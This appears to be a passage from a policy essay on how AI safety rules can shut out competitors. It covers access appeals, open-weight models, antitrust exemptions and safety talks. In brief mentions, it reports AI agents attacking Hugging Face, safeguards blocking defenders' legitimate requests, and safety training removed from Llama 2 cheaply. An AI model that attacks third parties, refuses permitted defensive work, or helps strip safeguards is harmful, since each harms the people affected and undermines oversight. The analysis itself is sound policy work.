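The institute gives an example of why this could matter for security. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff asked frontier models for help with the investigation, but safeguards blocked the requests. The staff instead completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model from China that they could run themselves. The case shows that a classifier can block a legitimate defender's requests in an emergency, though one case doesn't show how often defenders need an open model.

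The main objection is that publication is permanent, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). Safeguards can also be cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite a study in which researchers undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. An independent evaluation would therefore have to test what the model can do after someone has tried to strip its safeguards, because a model that passes with them intact could still be dangerous once published.

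The institute accepts that the published models must be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to release and no threat to the developers' intellectual property. It believes that such models exist but that the range is narrow. It cites a UK government estimate that the best open Chinese models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. The range could disappear if a Chinese model became dangerous, because an American model that beat it would probably be dangerous too, and the evaluators should then refuse to approve it. The trade needs a rule for that case. Otherwise, a developer could keep its antitrust protection while publishing nothing.

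OpenAI and Anthropic might not accept the bargain. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies oppose researchers and start-ups who want broad access. Meta already publishes models, so it would give up less.

*Position* (2025) takes a more cautious approach. It proposes requiring developers to release "analog" versions of their frontier models after a delay, each limited to a small fraction of the original's size. Outside researchers could use these analogs to study safety, since the paper argues that findings often carry over between sizes. The analogs would be less dangerous than the models the Manhattan Institute wants, but also much less useful to a start-up that needs a competitive product.

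In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly in October, Hanley and Rao (2026) argue that the companies don't need an antitrust exemption, so the public shouldn't have to bargain over one. They call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks for use until Washington offers "real leadership".

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies holding talks under existing law to define the project narrowly, limit the exchange of commercially sensitive information, make their own decisions, set safeguards on participation and examine whether the project excludes anyone. For example, four developers discussing jailbreaks could publish their conditions for joining, admit any developer that meets them, and have a lawyer end any discussion of launch dates. Such talks would help outsiders obtain safety methods,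 provided the conditions were no stricter than security required.

Relying on existing law puts small firms at a disadvantage. Just Security argues that legal uncertainty may deter start-ups more than large developers, because start-ups have fewer resources for legal reviews. The uncertainty may also limit large developers. Lawfare notes that the joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 covered only models already on sale, and suggests that the companies may have feared scrutiny if they included unreleased ones. Official guidance on sharing attacks and tests would reduce this deterrent without creating an exemption.

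Talks under existing law are the better place to start for that kind of cooperation, because participants can end them if they go wrong, whereas nobody can withdraw a published model. But existing law probably forbids a joint delay, however well the companies structure their meetings. If Congress allowed one, it should ask for something in return, as the Manhattan Institute argues.

### Which design closes which route

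The table assesses the designs against the five ways a safety rule can exclude a competitor. The entries are judgements based on the cases and texts above, not measurements.

| Design | Refused access | Withheld method | Rule built on one firm's technology | Control of the code | Fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria, reasons and appeal | Strong | None | None | Weak | None |
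| Balanced standards body | Partial, if it writes the criteria | None | Strong | Strong | Slightly worse, since taking part costs money |
| Fair licensing | None | Strong for patents, weak for secrets | Strong | None | Slightly worse, because of royalties |
| Free access to binding standards | None | None | Weak | Partial | Slight help |
| Thresholds | None | None | None | None | Strong |
| Independent auditors | Partial, if they examine refusals | None | Weak | Partial | Worse |
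| Embedded evaluators | Partial, on the same condition | None | None | None | Worse |
| Antitrust protection in return for open weights | Partial, with an older or weaker model | Weak | None | None | None |
| Open safety talks under existing law | None | Partial | None | Weak | Slight help |

The designs that provide the most oversight also tend to cost the most, so a law that requires audits or embedded evaluators should probably include a threshold. Secret methods remain the hardest problem, because only the talks do much to address them and a developer can decline to take part.

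### One appeal from start to finish

Suppose a developer that sells its own scanning product refuses a software-testing start-up access to a restricted cyber model. A balanced standards body has published the criteria for access. The developer must give reasons for the refusal, an auditor can read the developer's files, and a standing panel of three experts with no stake in the market hears appeals. A public fund covers the panel's costs, so the start-up pays only for its own time.

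| Step | Days | Who newly sees hazardous detail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer considers the application | 14 | Nobody |
| It sends a written reason: the start-up doesn't isolate its clients' data well enough | 3 | Nobody |
| The start-up appeals and submits a security report | 7 | Nobody |
| Two auditors check the report and compare the firm with accepted applicants | 14 | Two auditors |
| The panel decides | 7 | Three panel members |

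The appeal takes 45 days in total. Anthropic currently lets refused applicants reapply after seven days and aims to decide this kind of application in two weeks. If it met that target, a start-up that guessed its mistake correctly would get access after 35 days, and each wrong guess would add 21 days. Reapplying would therefore be faster than the appeal if the first guess were right, but slower if the start-up needed a second guess, which would bring the total to 56 days.

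When a refusal is honest, written reasons would bring most of the benefit. A start-up that received them on day 17, could fix the fault at once and could reapply immediately would have access on day 31, without an appeal. The panel matters when the stated reason isn't the real one. If the auditors found that the developer had accepted three accounting firms with weaker isolation, the start-up could win a case that it couldn't win under the present rules, whatever new evidence it offered.

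Even if the start-up wins its appeal, it loses time to the developer. If comparable open models arrive after four months, a 45-day wait takes up more than a third of the period in which access is most valuable, and the developer sells its own scanner during that wait. The panel could reduce the loss by letting the start-up work under supervision at an independent laboratory until the appeal is decided.

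The safety risk comes from the five extra readers. The start-up can answer a complaint about data isolation without seeing hazardous material, but the auditors and the panel may need to know which attacks the model can perform to judge whether the precaution is proportionate. Suppose each reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever leaking something. If 100 appeals each used five new readers, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. If the same five people handled every appeal, it would be about 0.5%, as long as reading more files didn't make them more likely to leak. A small permanent panel is therefore much safer than a new one for each case, though companies would also find it easier to lobby.

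The start-up's security report and client references could also help the developer's scanning business, so the start-up should send them directly to the auditors, who should tell the developer only whether the report and references meet the criterion.

The developer will also ask who is responsible if the panel admits the start-up and one of its employees misuses the model. A developer that remained fully liable for a customer it had tried to refuse would have good reason to fight every appeal, but one with no liability might stop monitoring that customer. A workable rule would not hold the developer liable for the admission itself, but would hold it responsible for monitoring the start-up as carefully as its other customers.
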